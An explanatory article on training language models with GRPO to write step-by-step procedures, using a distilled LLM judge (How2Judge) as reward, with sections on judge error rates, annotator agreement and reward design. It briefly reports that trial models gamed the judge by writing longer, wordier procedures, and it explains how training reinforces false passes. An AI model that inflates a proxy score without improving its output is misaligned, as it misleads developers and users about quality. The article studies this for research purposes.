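# Training Language Models to Write Procedures with a Judge's Score as the Reward, and Checking the Gains with Other Judges

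## Why a judge's score is used to train models that write instructions

A procedure is an ordered list of steps for achieving a stated goal, such as replacing a tap or filing a tax return. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train language models to write better procedures. The model produces many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or computer code, a short program can calculate the score. No such program exists for household repairs or legal formalities, so developers often use a second language model to grade the first model's answers. It is hard to tell whether a rising grade means the instructions have improved.

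People often ask chatbots for how-to advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that 8.5% of them were about how-to advice. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share is roughly 220 million messages a day. Demand for step-by-step instructions is probably higher, because the classification counts recipes, health and fitness, and programming separately. These figures cover only ChatGPT. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to two public collections of chatbot logs and found lower shares, 5.5% in LMSYS-Chat and 3.4% in WildChat, although those logs come from open research endpoints rather than a commercial service. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, and practical guidance, the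 wider category that includes how-to advice, was still among the leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

### A flat sale without the waiting period

One example from Chang and colleagues shows why such answers are hard to grade. The goal is to sell one's share of a flat that several people own together. The reference procedure, a set of steps taken from a web document, runs roughly as follows:

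1. Write a notice to all the co-owners with the terms of the sale.
2. Have a notary put the terms into a notarial document.
3. Post the document to each co-owner, with a list of contents, and get a receipt.
4. Wait 30 days, during which any co-owner may decide to buy the share.
5. Sell to an outsider.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same request in five steps: a notary drafts the notice, the seller posts it and keeps the receipt, the notary prepares the sale agreement, the seller signs, and the registered papers come back. The seller signs the transfer without giving the co-owners time to respond, and the other steps cannot make up for that. A reader who did not know the rule would find little to object to, because the answer is fluent, has the right number of steps, and mentions every resource listed with the request.

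Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's GPT 5 both included the waiting period. Their wording differs from the reference and from each other, and both put the notary first, which does no harm. Neither states how long the wait lasts, but the judge in *How2Everything* passed both answers. A stricter reader might want them to specify the 30 days. Most procedures have a similar boundary between gaps the user can fill and gaps that make the plan fail.

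Most instructions can't practically be tested by carrying out the steps. Chang and colleagues distinguish procedures that a computer can execute, for example in a simulated household, from those that a model can only describe, and nearly everything people ask about in daily life is in the second group. The project's announcement, Ai2's *How2Everything* (2026), gives the examples of going through a divorce and rewiring an electrical panel, which nobody would do just to check a chatbot's steps. Earlier benchmarks often tested only part of the skill, such as putting shuffled steps back in order. That is easy to mark, but a model can order given steps correctly and still forget one when it has to write them all.

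Longer procedures are also more likely to contain a fatal error. In a regression on seven models' answers that controlled for topic, each additional required step lowered the odds of passing the judge by about 20%. The models had to write exactly as many steps as the reference contained, so some of that effect may come from longer answers having more places to go wrong.

### Counting shared words

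The easiest way to grade a procedure is to compare its wording with a reference procedure. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates the fractions of the answer's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of these four fractions and multiplies it by a penalty if the answer is shorter than the reference. The penalty is exp(1 − *r*/*c*), where *c* is the number of words in the answer and *r* is the number in the reference.

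In the flat sale example, BLEU would score a procedure with a missing step far higher than a sound procedure in different wording. Deleting the waiting step from the 66-word reference leaves 53 words. Almost every sequence of words still matches, the penalty for the shorter length is 0.78, and the BLEU score is about 0.76 out of 1. The three models' answers, one faulty and two that passed, all have the same longest run of words in common with the reference, "letter with a list of contents", which the request had included as one of the resources.

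Overlap still has some value, though, and some of the best evidence comes from a paper with the same lead author as *How2Everything*. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that real users had compared. When BLEU was computed against five references written by other language models, the higher-scoring answer was the one the user preferred 74.2% of the time. The figure was 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score answers, and 65.1% for simply picking the longer answer. Training on BLEU also raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when the same model was trained on the reward model's scores.

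The method has weaknesses even in the setting it was designed for. With references from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than the rule of choosing the longer answer. Overlap also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look different. A further difficulty for procedures is that the experiment used the preferences of people reading two answers on a screen as its standard. A reader can prefer the smoother account of how to sell a flat without having tried to follow it.

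Another easily computed measure is the probability that a model assigns to the reference steps. In *How2Everything*, Chang and colleagues ranked nine saved versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by this probability and by a judge's verdicts on the procedures they wrote. The two rankings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.23, though they agreed closely for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The probability is therefore not a reliable substitute for the verdicts, although the comparison doesn't show which measure is right.

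### Paying people to read

Human readers can notice a missing waiting period, but they are slow and expensive. Chang and colleagues spent 3,600 dollars on having three annotators label 200 procedures for critical failures, meaning faults that would prevent the goal from being achieved or make the steps unusable. Each label cost 6 dollars and, at the hourly rate they paid, took about 13 minutes. One of their training runs had 1,000 steps, with four requests per step and eight answers per request, or some 32,000 answers. Having a person read each answer once would cost around 192,000 dollars and take nearly 7,000 hours, and training would have to stop at every step until the readers finished. GPT 5 can grade 7,000 procedures for about 15 dollars.

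Human annotators also often disagree. In the pilot rounds, many either marked every departure from the reference as critical or overlooked plain failures because the text read well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27. Better training material and a qualification test raised it to 0.59 in the final round. The researchers had excluded procedures that require specialist knowledge, so these figures cover only procedures that lay readers can judge. Grading instructions for an electrical panel would require paying electricians their professional rates.

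### Policy, reward and judge

The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. A *judge* is a language model that scores another model's answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, notes that a judge can apply criteria suited to the task, explain its verdict, and scale in a way that human grading does not. It also notes that the wording of a judge's instructions can shift the result, and that judges inherit biases from their training text and can be inconsistent. For example, a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second in a direct comparison.

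Many judges work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning one into a reward:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the request, y the answer, each c one of the K criteria, s the judge's score on that criterion, and w its weight. A rubric for the flat sale might put a heavy weight on the waiting period and a light one on keeping the receipt. *How2Everything* uses a simpler method, in which the judge looks for critical failures and fails the answer if it finds any.

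*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that in mathematics and programming, a program determines the reward by comparing the answer with a known result or running the code against unit tests, which requires something definite to check against. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible for tasks that lack this, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they introduce "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier", which is the judge. *Autorubric* (2026) also distinguishes between the two kinds of reward. With a rubric, a person can read the criteria and see why an answer received its score, but no program can confirm that the score is correct.

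However, a reward isn't trustworthy merely because a program computes it. *BLEUBERI* treats BLEU as a verifiable reward, which it is in the sense that anyone can recompute the score and get the same figure, but the score only measures overlap with a reference. A BLEU score and a judge's verdict are both *proxies*, measurable scores that stand in for the quality actually wanted. Unlike an arithmetic answer, which is right if it matches the known answer, a procedure can pass the judge and fail in practice, or fail the judge and work.

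### One judge in two roles

*How2Everything*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in February 2026, is an example of training on such a proxy. Chang and colleagues extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages on 14 topics, set aside 7,000 as a test called How2Bench, and drew their training examples from the rest. How2Judge, an open 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to reproduce GPT 5's verdicts, supplied the central part of the reward. After training, three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters had pass rates on How2Bench 10 to 13 percentage points higher, as scored by How2Judge. The researchers then had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore the answers, and tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks of other abilities. They describe the score as a proxy that does not guarantee a procedure is correct in the real world.

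Those further checks were needed because How2Judge had been used both to train the models and to measure their progress. Suppose a judge passes 80% of sound procedures and wrongly passes 20% of faulty ones, which is close to How2Judge's record against human labels. If 20% of a model's procedures are sound, the judge will pass 32% of the total, made up of 16 points from sound procedures and 16 from faulty ones. Now suppose that training lifts the pass rate to 44%. The share of sound procedures may have doubled to 40%, or it may have stayed at 20% while the faulty procedures changed so that the judge now passes 35% of them. A mixture of the two could also produce 44%, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish between these cases.

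Training reinforces whatever raises the judge's score, whether or not the procedures get better. In trial runs without a length limit, Ai2 found that models learned to raise their scores by writing longer, wordier procedures. Testing such a model on new requests with the same judge would not expose the problem, because the judge would make the same mistakes on the new answers.

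## How the judge decides whether a procedure would fail

How2Judge compares each answer with a reference procedure and checks for faults serious enough to make the plan fail. Its verdicts therefore depend on the quality of the references and on which faults Chang and colleagues trained it to treat as serious. They worked out both before the training.

### From web pages to reference procedures

The data pipeline, How2Mine, starts from DCLM, a large collection of web pages. One automatic classifier picks out tutorials and how-to guides, and another sorts them by topic. The researchers sampled evenly across 14 topics, from food and dining to crime and law, to get 980,000 pages. They then ran five stages, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for all but the second:

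1. GPT-4.1 decides whether the page contains a sequence of at least three steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. If so, it writes out the goal and the steps.
2. A simple program discards procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and any that keep repeating the same phrases.
3. GPT-4.1 filters out procedures that would be hard to judge from the text alone.
4. GPT-4.1 rewrites the goal to make it more specific, removes optional steps, and lists the resources that the steps mention.
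5. GPT-4.1 checks that the steps achieve the goal, form a single sequence, and make sense without outside context.

The filter removes instructions tied to a named product or organisation, pure calculations, tasks that involve clicking through a particular program, open-ended creative projects, loose lists of tips, and procedures that couldn't work. A judge with only a reference would often get such cases wrong, because menus change and people's tastes differ. In a breakdown of 140,000 tutorial pages, 70% had a procedure before the filter and 24% had one after it. The full run kept a larger share, 351,162 procedures or 36% of the pages, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The run cost 5,717 dollars, or less than two cents per procedure.

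Rewriting narrows the range of good answers, which makes judging easier, but it also makes the requests less realistic. For example, the request about selling a share of a flat mentions "the required legal procedure for notifying co-owners", a hint that few real users would give. GPT-4.1 also has to choose one option when a page offers alternatives, and turn every "don't" into a positive action or delete it. The reference that the judge relies on may therefore lack a warning that was on the original page.

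How2Bench, the 7,000-item test, has 500 procedures from each topic. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 whether each reference procedure would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6% of them. This is weak evidence of their quality because GPT-4.1 had also extracted, rewritten and checked the same procedures.

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later ran a similar check with human reviewers. It used GPT-4.1 to clean up procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, and three people reviewed 200 of the results. A majority judged 81.5% of them correct, meaning that the cleaned-up version kept the necessary steps, dropped the unnecessary ones and had a logical order. This is a stricter test on different pages, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that human reviewers would reject more than 3.4% of the How2Bench references.

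### What counts as a critical failure

The tested model receives the goal, the resources and the number of steps, and writes one sentence per step. The judge then receives the goal, the reference and the model's procedure. The paper's notation also includes the resource list as an input to the judge, but the published judge prompt doesn't include it.

Chang and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the reference as certain to work, though not as the only way to reach the goal. They also tell it to use as little outside knowledge as possible. For the flat sale, then, the judge doesn't have to know property law. It has to decide whether leaving out the reference's 30-day wait would defeat the goal. The prompt groups critical failures into three families, with worked examples:

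| Family | Kinds of failure | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Conflict with the goal; conflict with the reference that defeats the goal | Soaking lentils for 30 minutes when the reference soaks them for 8 hours |
| Logical or structural faults | Steps that conflict with each other; incoherence; severe vagueness | Cutting wood into five equal pieces, then arranging them from largest to smallest |
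| Missing or extra actions | Omitting an essential step; adding an unnecessary or harmful one; pointless repetition | House-training a dog without praising it |

The judge should accept differences in wording or level of detail, changes of order that don't affect the outcome, practical extra steps, and omissions that another step implies. For example, instructions for posting a parcel can leave out removing old labels, because the reader may well be using a new box. Vagueness can be critical, however. Instructions for photographing moving subjects can tell the reader to set a shutter speed of at least 1/500 of a second, but telling them to set an "appropriate value" would be a failure.

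Some of the prompt's examples are stricter than its definition of a critical failure. By definition, a critical failure prevents the goal or makes the steps unusable, yet the prompt counts a repeated shampooing step in a head lice treatment as a critical failure. An extra wash is unlikely to stop the treatment from working. The prompt also treats unnecessary extra actions as failures but allows neutral ones, so the judge has to decide whether an extra action is unnecessary or neutral.

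How2Judge sometimes applies these standards inconsistently. One test item asks for a laboratory procedure that copies a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, in a machine that heats and cools the sample in cycles. The reference gives the temperatures and times. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to run a program "optimized for" the task, and How2Judge failed it for vagueness. But it passed Claude 4.5 Opus's answer, which was to run the program with "appropriate cycling conditions". Neither answer gives any temperatures or times, so both should fail by the standard of the photography example. Claude's answer therefore looks like a *false pass*, a faulty answer that the judge accepts. GPT 5 declined to give laboratory instructions, which also counts as a failure, so a low score can partly reflect caution.

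The judge writes out its reasoning first and then lists every critical failure it has found, with the steps involved. An empty list is a pass, and a list with any entry is a fail. Chang and colleagues call this protocol How2Score. A model's score on a test set D is the share of its procedures that pass:

Score(D) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[J(g, R, S, Ŝ) = no failure]

Here g is the goal, R the resource list, S the reference steps, Ŝ the model's steps, and J the judge's verdict. The term in square brackets is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the sum runs over all items in D. For example, GPT 5's score of 68.0% on How2Bench means about 4,760 of its 7,000 procedures passed.

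A procedure with one fatal gap gets the same verdict as a procedure with five. This is often reasonable for a user, since a flat sale, for example, goes wrong either way. But the verdict doesn't show which of two failed procedures came closer to working, and that matters when the verdict is used as a reward.

### Agreement between people, and between people and judges

The three people who labelled 200 procedures for Chang and colleagues came from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They first studied five examples of critical failures and six of acceptable variations. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of their agreement, compares two rates of disagreement:

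α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often annotators disagreed, and Dₑ is how often they would have disagreed if the same labels had been assigned to the procedures at random. The majority labeled about half of the 200 procedures faulty, so random labels would disagree about half the time. The final round's alpha of 0.593 therefore means that any two annotators disagreed on roughly 20% of the procedures. With three annotators, this corresponds to a two-to-one vote on about 60 of the 200. The "human majority" label on those procedures would have flipped if one of the two annotators in the majority had changed their mind.

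Rahmani and colleagues used the same definition for *StepBench* and had three annotators label 200 model-written procedures based on wikiHow. The annotators' alpha was 0.612, so agreement around 0.6 may be typical for this definition, at least on everyday tasks.

Chang and colleagues first considered labeling where each procedure first fails. In mathematics, researchers often train models to find the first wrong step in a solution, because everything after it is suspect. But when annotators had to agree on the location of the first failure in a procedure, alpha fell to 0.307. In the flat sale, for example, one reader might place the failure where the waiting period should have been, and another at the signing that came too soon. How2Judge listed both. People agree much better on whether a procedure contains a critical failure than on where it is, so the researchers settled on a yes-or-no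 verdict.

The researchers then gave the same 200 procedures to five leading models and compared each model's verdicts with the human majority. Agreement ranged from 76.5% to 83.0%, with GPT 5 the highest. Agreement between each annotator and the other two ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%. They concluded that GPT 5 performs about as well as an individual annotator.

The gap between GPT 5 and the annotators may be smaller than these figures suggest. Rahmani and colleagues reported 87.2% to 90.5% for their annotators, but they left out procedures on which the other two people disagreed. Chang and colleagues don't say how they handled such ties, but their figures are consistent with the same rule, which would give an average of about 87% with split votes on about 30% of procedures. The judges, however, had to match the majority on every procedure, including those with split votes.

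All of these figures measure agreement between readers. Like the judges, the annotators compared the text with a reference, and nobody carried out the steps.

### Training a small judge on GPT 5's verdicts

GPT 5 is affordable for a single evaluation but becomes expensive over many runs, and other researchers can't reliably reproduce results that depend on a company's online model. Chang and colleagues therefore used *distillation*, training a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. They collected 72,920 GPT 5 annotations of procedures from 14 models, ranging from half-trained 1-billion-parameter ones to GPT 5 itself. GPT 5 judged each procedure twice, and the researchers kept only cases where both verdicts matched. They removed any overlap with the 200 human-labelled procedures, then trained Qwen 3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the rest to create How2Judge.

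Judging that many procedures twice would cost a little over 300 dollars at the price of a How2Bench evaluation, compared with about 440,000 dollars for human labels at 6 dollars each. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts gave How2Judge cleaner training examples, but it probably also removed many borderline procedures, leaving fewer examples of the cases that are hardest to decide.

Rahmani and colleagues used nearly the same method to train StepEval, another copy of Qwen 3 8B, on 82,000 GPT 5 annotations. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human majority.

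| Judge | Human-labelled set | All procedures | Faulty procedures | Sound procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | Chang and colleagues | 83.0% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| How2Judge | Chang and colleagues | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT 5 | Rahmani and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| StepEval | Rahmani and colleagues | 82.5% | 80.2% | 84.8% |

Chang and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a sample of 98 faulty and 102 sound procedures. If those counts are right, How2Judge passed 20 of the faulty procedures and failed 19 of the sound ones. StepEval's false-pass rate is also about one in five. The two results together are better evidence than either alone because they come from different procedures and different human labels. But both projects used the same definition, nearly the same prompt and the same teacher, so a flaw in any of those would affect both results.

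How2Judge agreed with GPT 5 on 90.5% of the human-labelled procedures and disagreed on the other 19. Since there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the judges matched the human majority in each of those 19 cases. The totals imply that GPT 5 matched it 12 times and How2Judge 7 times, and that both judges contradicted the majority on another 27 procedures. GPT 5 therefore makes 27 of How2Judge's 39 errors too, and rescoring with GPT 5 would not reveal them.

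Distillation may work less well where judging takes more reasoning. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate example judgments, the same method used for How2Judge. The judge improved least on the types of question where judging most often required reasoning. That trend covers only five categories, and the judge compared two answers rather than looking for critical failures. How2Judge matched the human majority on only five fewer procedures than its teacher did, so any such loss was small on these examples, which were relatively easy.

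### How far the error rates can be trusted

How2Judge agreed with the majority on 161 of the 200 examples (80.5%), so the standard error is √(0.805 × 0.195 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 86%. The false-pass rate of 20% is less certain because it is based on only 98 faulty procedures, and its 95% interval is about 12% to 28%. The sample also doesn't show that GPT 5 is the better judge, since a split of 12 to 7 could easily arise by chance.

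The human study's sample also leaves out procedures that need specialist knowledge, which are probably the hardest to judge. But Chang and colleagues included health, law, industry, and electronics and hardware in How2Bench, and many procedures on those topics probably need such knowledge. Qwen 3 8B passed on 26% of the industrial procedures and 60% of those about education and jobs. Some of that gap may come from the judge rather than the model, but the human study isn't enough to tell how much.

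The judge's false-pass rate also varies with the procedures it scores. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, passed on only 6% of How2Bench after all its training. If How2Judge had accepted 20% of that model's faulty procedures, the pass rate would have been much higher. Presumably most of the model's mistakes were obvious. The 20% figure is an average over the mixture of faults in the annotated sample, and a model trained against the judge may come to produce a different mixture.

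The share of passes that are correct also depends on how many of a model's procedures are sound. In the annotated sample, where about half of the procedures were sound, How2Judge passed 103, and people agreed with 83 of those passes, or 81%. In the earlier example of a model with a 32% pass rate, only a fifth of the procedures were sound, and half of the passes were wrong.

### Scoring many criteria instead of looking for one failure

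Judges that work from a rubric make several smaller decisions, which a weighted sum combines into one reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common version, which divides the weighted sum of true-or-false verdicts by the total of the positive weights:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · 1[zₖ = True] / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here zₖ is the verdict on criterion k, wₖ is its weight, and x and y are the request and the answer, as before. An answer that meets every positive criterion scores 1. Criteria with negative weights describe mistakes, and each mistake the judge finds lowers the score.

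A rubric for the flat sale might give 3 points for notifying the co-owners in writing, 5 for the waiting period and 1 for keeping the receipt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer would earn 4 of the 9 points, or 0.44, even though the sale would go wrong. Adding a criterion worth −4 for signing before the co-owners can respond would lower its score to 0, matching How2Score's result. A rubric can therefore give an answer 0 because of a single mistake, but only if the rubric's author anticipated that mistake and gave it enough weight.

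Rubrics give partial credit, and they let the judge answer narrower questions, such as whether an answer mentions a waiting period, rather than whether a whole procedure would work. An expert can also add requirements that a web page leaves out. But someone has to write criteria and weights for every request, and judging each criterion separately takes one judge call per criterion. How2Score needs one reference procedure per request and one judge call per answer, so it can cover hundreds of thousands of procedures.

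Small changes in how a judge answers can also alter its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues tested two judges on medical and scientific questions, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the correct answer. Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. Compared with explaining first, it led the judges to recognise more of the criteria that answers had met, but also to accept more criteria that the answers hadn't met. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false made the judgments more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but not consistently more accurate. How2Judge explains before giving its verdict, and Chang and colleagues don't report trying the opposite order.

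## Turning the verdict into a reward

How2Judge passes or fails a procedure, and training can count a pass as a reward of 1 and a fail as 0. That number doesn't indicate which words the model should change. Chang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. In GRPO, the model answers the same request several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

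### Learning from eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight procedures for the flat sale and the judge passes three of them. GRPO then works as follows:

1. Average the rewards. Three passes out of eight give a mean of 0.375.
2. Calculate the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Here it is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484.
3. Give each answer an *advantage*, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward. Each pass gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each fail gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77.
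4. Adjust the model's parameters so that the text of the three passing answers becomes more likely and the text of the five failing ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

Every token (a word or part of a word) gets the advantage of the answer it belongs to. If a passing procedure contains both the waiting period and a clumsy phrase, training makes both more likely. But the waiting period should appear more often in passing answers than in failing ones, while the clumsy phrase should be about equally common in both. So over many groups, only the waiting period becomes more likely. Training also reinforces any other habit that is more common in passing answers, whether or not it makes the procedure better.

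Standard GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the answer, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. Many versions add a penalty for drifting from the original model. GRPO uses the group's mean reward to estimate how much reward an answer should get, so unlike some older methods, it doesn't need a second network to predict it. The drawback is that the model can learn only from differences within a group.

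Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show exactly how much the differences matter. For pass-or-fail rewards, they prove that the update from one request is

g = σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here G is the number of answers in the group, k is the number that pass, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The terms s₊ and s₋ are the average directions in which to move the parameters to make the passing and the failing answers, respectively, more likely. The multiplier σ is 0.5 when four of eight answers pass, 0.48 when three pass, 0.33 when one passes, and zero when none or all pass. The proof covers the first update after the policy writes its answers, before clipping has any effect.

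### When all eight verdicts agree

If the judge fails every answer in a group, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if it passes every answer. The model learns nothing about which procedures work, even if some of the eight were much closer to working than others. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance of a silent group is

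p^G + (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.3 and G = 8, this comes to 0.3⁸ + 0.7⁸, or about 6%. Qwen3-4B passed about 30% of How2Bench before training, so silent groups might seem a minor problem.

However, requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a pass rate of 5% and the other half 55%. The average is still 30%, but about 34% of groups are silent, nearly all of them on the hard requests. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% would be silent. Even with groups of 64, 17% would be silent, partly because the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never. There is no equivalent figure for procedures, but pass rates on How2Bench vary with the topic and the number of steps, so the true share was probably well above 6%.

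A judge's mistake can also give a group a training signal. If all eight procedures leave out the waiting period and the judge overlooks the fault in one of them, that procedure's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or +2.65, about twice the advantage of each pass in the group with three passes. GRPO gives its largest advantages to rare successes, which is useful when the success is real, but it calculates the advantage of a false pass in the same way.

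### The three-part reward

For training, Chang and colleagues sampled 100,000 procedures, balanced across the 14 topics. They removed candidate test items that were too close in meaning to any training example. A run used only about 4,000 of the training requests, or 4%, and the model wrote a group of eight answers to each.

The reward for each answer is the sum of three parts:

- **The verdict** is 1 if How2Judge finds no critical failure and 0 otherwise.
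- **The format check** is 1 if the answer is a list numbered consecutively from 1 with the requested number of steps, and 0 otherwise. A simple program does the checking.
- **The length reward** compares the answer's length in tokens with that of the reference procedure. If r is the ratio between them, the reward is 1 when r is between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that band it is

R(r) = exp(−5 · (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

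An answer 1.34 times as long as the reference gets exp(−0.875), or about 0.42, and one 1.53 times as long gets about 0.13. The formula penalises short answers in the same way, so an answer at 0.66 times the reference length also gets 0.42.

The totals for some typical answers show how the parts trade off against each other:

| Answer | Verdict | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, correct format, reference length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
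| Passes, correct format, 1.53 times the length | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Fails, correct format, reference length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Passes, one step too many, reference length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fails, correct format, 1.53 times the length | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

A correctly formatted answer that passes, even a very long one, always scores higher than one that fails, because the length reward never quite reaches zero. But a passing procedure with one step too many scores no higher than a faulty procedure with the right number of steps. If a group contained only answers of those two kinds, every total would be 2 and the group would provide no training signal, even though the verdicts differed.

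The format and length rewards also affect the training update when the verdicts agree. Suppose the judge fails all eight answers, all have the correct format, and seven are within the length band while one is 1.34 times the reference length. The seven have a total reward of 2 and the long one has 1.42. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the long answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has +0.38. This pushes the model strongly towards shorter answers and gives it no information about why all eight procedures would fail. Because of the division, the advantages would be the same if the long answer had been 1.25 times the reference length, with a length reward of 0.73.

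In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify this loss of scale as a general problem with adding rewards before applying GRPO. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both rewards. They instead calculate advantages for each reward separately and then add them. They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs, the median scores on both rewards ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation worked less well, because the model failed to learn the format.

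Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one, whatever weights the researchers choose. They recommend granting the easy reward only if the answer scores well enough on the hard one. In the procedure task, this would mean giving points for length and format only to answers that pass the judge. Groups in which every answer fails would then provide no training signal, so the model would no longer learn about length from them.

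The format check probably did little harm in *How2Everything*. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026), a paper on image recognition, warns that a format reward can reach its maximum early in training and dilute more informative rewards. But subtracting the mean removes the format reward when every answer in a group has the correct format, so it can only interfere while some answers still fail the check. Instruction-trained models rarely fail it on this task. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, for example, wrote the wrong number of steps for 0.03% of How2Bench requests. When all the answers in a group got the same verdict, most of the remaining signal must therefore have come from length.

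### Getting more out of the judge

Several methods aim to reduce the number of silent groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two that change which requests the model trains on. DAPO replaces silent groups with newly sampled ones, while GRESO tries to predict which requests will produce silent groups and skips them. Both save training steps, but neither helps a model learn from a request it always fails. Replacing groups also requires generating extra answers. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, the model learned fastest with DAPO but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

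Another approach replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with a finer score. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has the judge compare the answers within a group over repeated rounds. It then rescales their accumulated scores so that the best answer gets about 1 and the worst gets 0, and adds a pass-or-fail format reward. Eight faulty procedures for the flat sale would then usually get different rewards, and the model could learn from the one that came closest. But the best of the eight would get the same top score as a sound procedure, because the rescaling depends only on the order and spacing of scores within a group.

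Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, compared a pass-or-fail reward with a finer one when training a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds the right documents. With the pass-or-fail reward, the answers received different rewards in only 6.5% of groups. The finer reward combined a graded measure of the search results with a judge's scores on four criteria, derived from experts' comments on about 100 rewritten questions. With the finer reward, that share rose to 44%, and search results improved by up to 6%. The 6.5% starting figure is unusually low, so a finer score would probably help less on procedures, where the model begins with a pass rate of 27% to 39%.

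*Grad2Reward* tackles a different weakness, which is that GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, estimate how much each token contributed to the judge's verdict and divide the reward accordingly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method has four steps:

1. The judge gives its verdict on a criterion, true or false.
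2. A single backward pass through the judge calculates how the probability of that verdict would change with small changes to each token's embedding.
3. Multiplying this gradient by the embedding itself gives each token a contribution score.
4. The method converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and gives each token its share of the reward.

*Grad2Reward* computes each token's advantage from its own reward and the rewards of all later tokens. The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, and a larger model scored the results. On a set of research questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9 with *Grad2Reward* and 65.9 with ordinary GRPO. On medical questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with *Grad2Reward* beat a stronger baseline by 3.8 points.

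In the flat sale example, such a method could in principle give most of the credit to the waiting period. But it wouldn't help if the reward were a single pass-or-fail check and every answer failed, since any share of a zero reward is zero. It would also need adapting for How2Judge, which writes an explanation before giving a verdict. And a token's share reflects its influence on the judge, so if the judge scores an answer highly for a bad reason, the credit goes to the words that led to that reason.

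### Gains on How2Bench

The simple sum of three rewards worked well enough to raise the scores of all three models that Chang and colleagues trained:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 | 43.52 | 13.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 | 48.62 | 10.10 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.30 | 37.89 | 10.59 |

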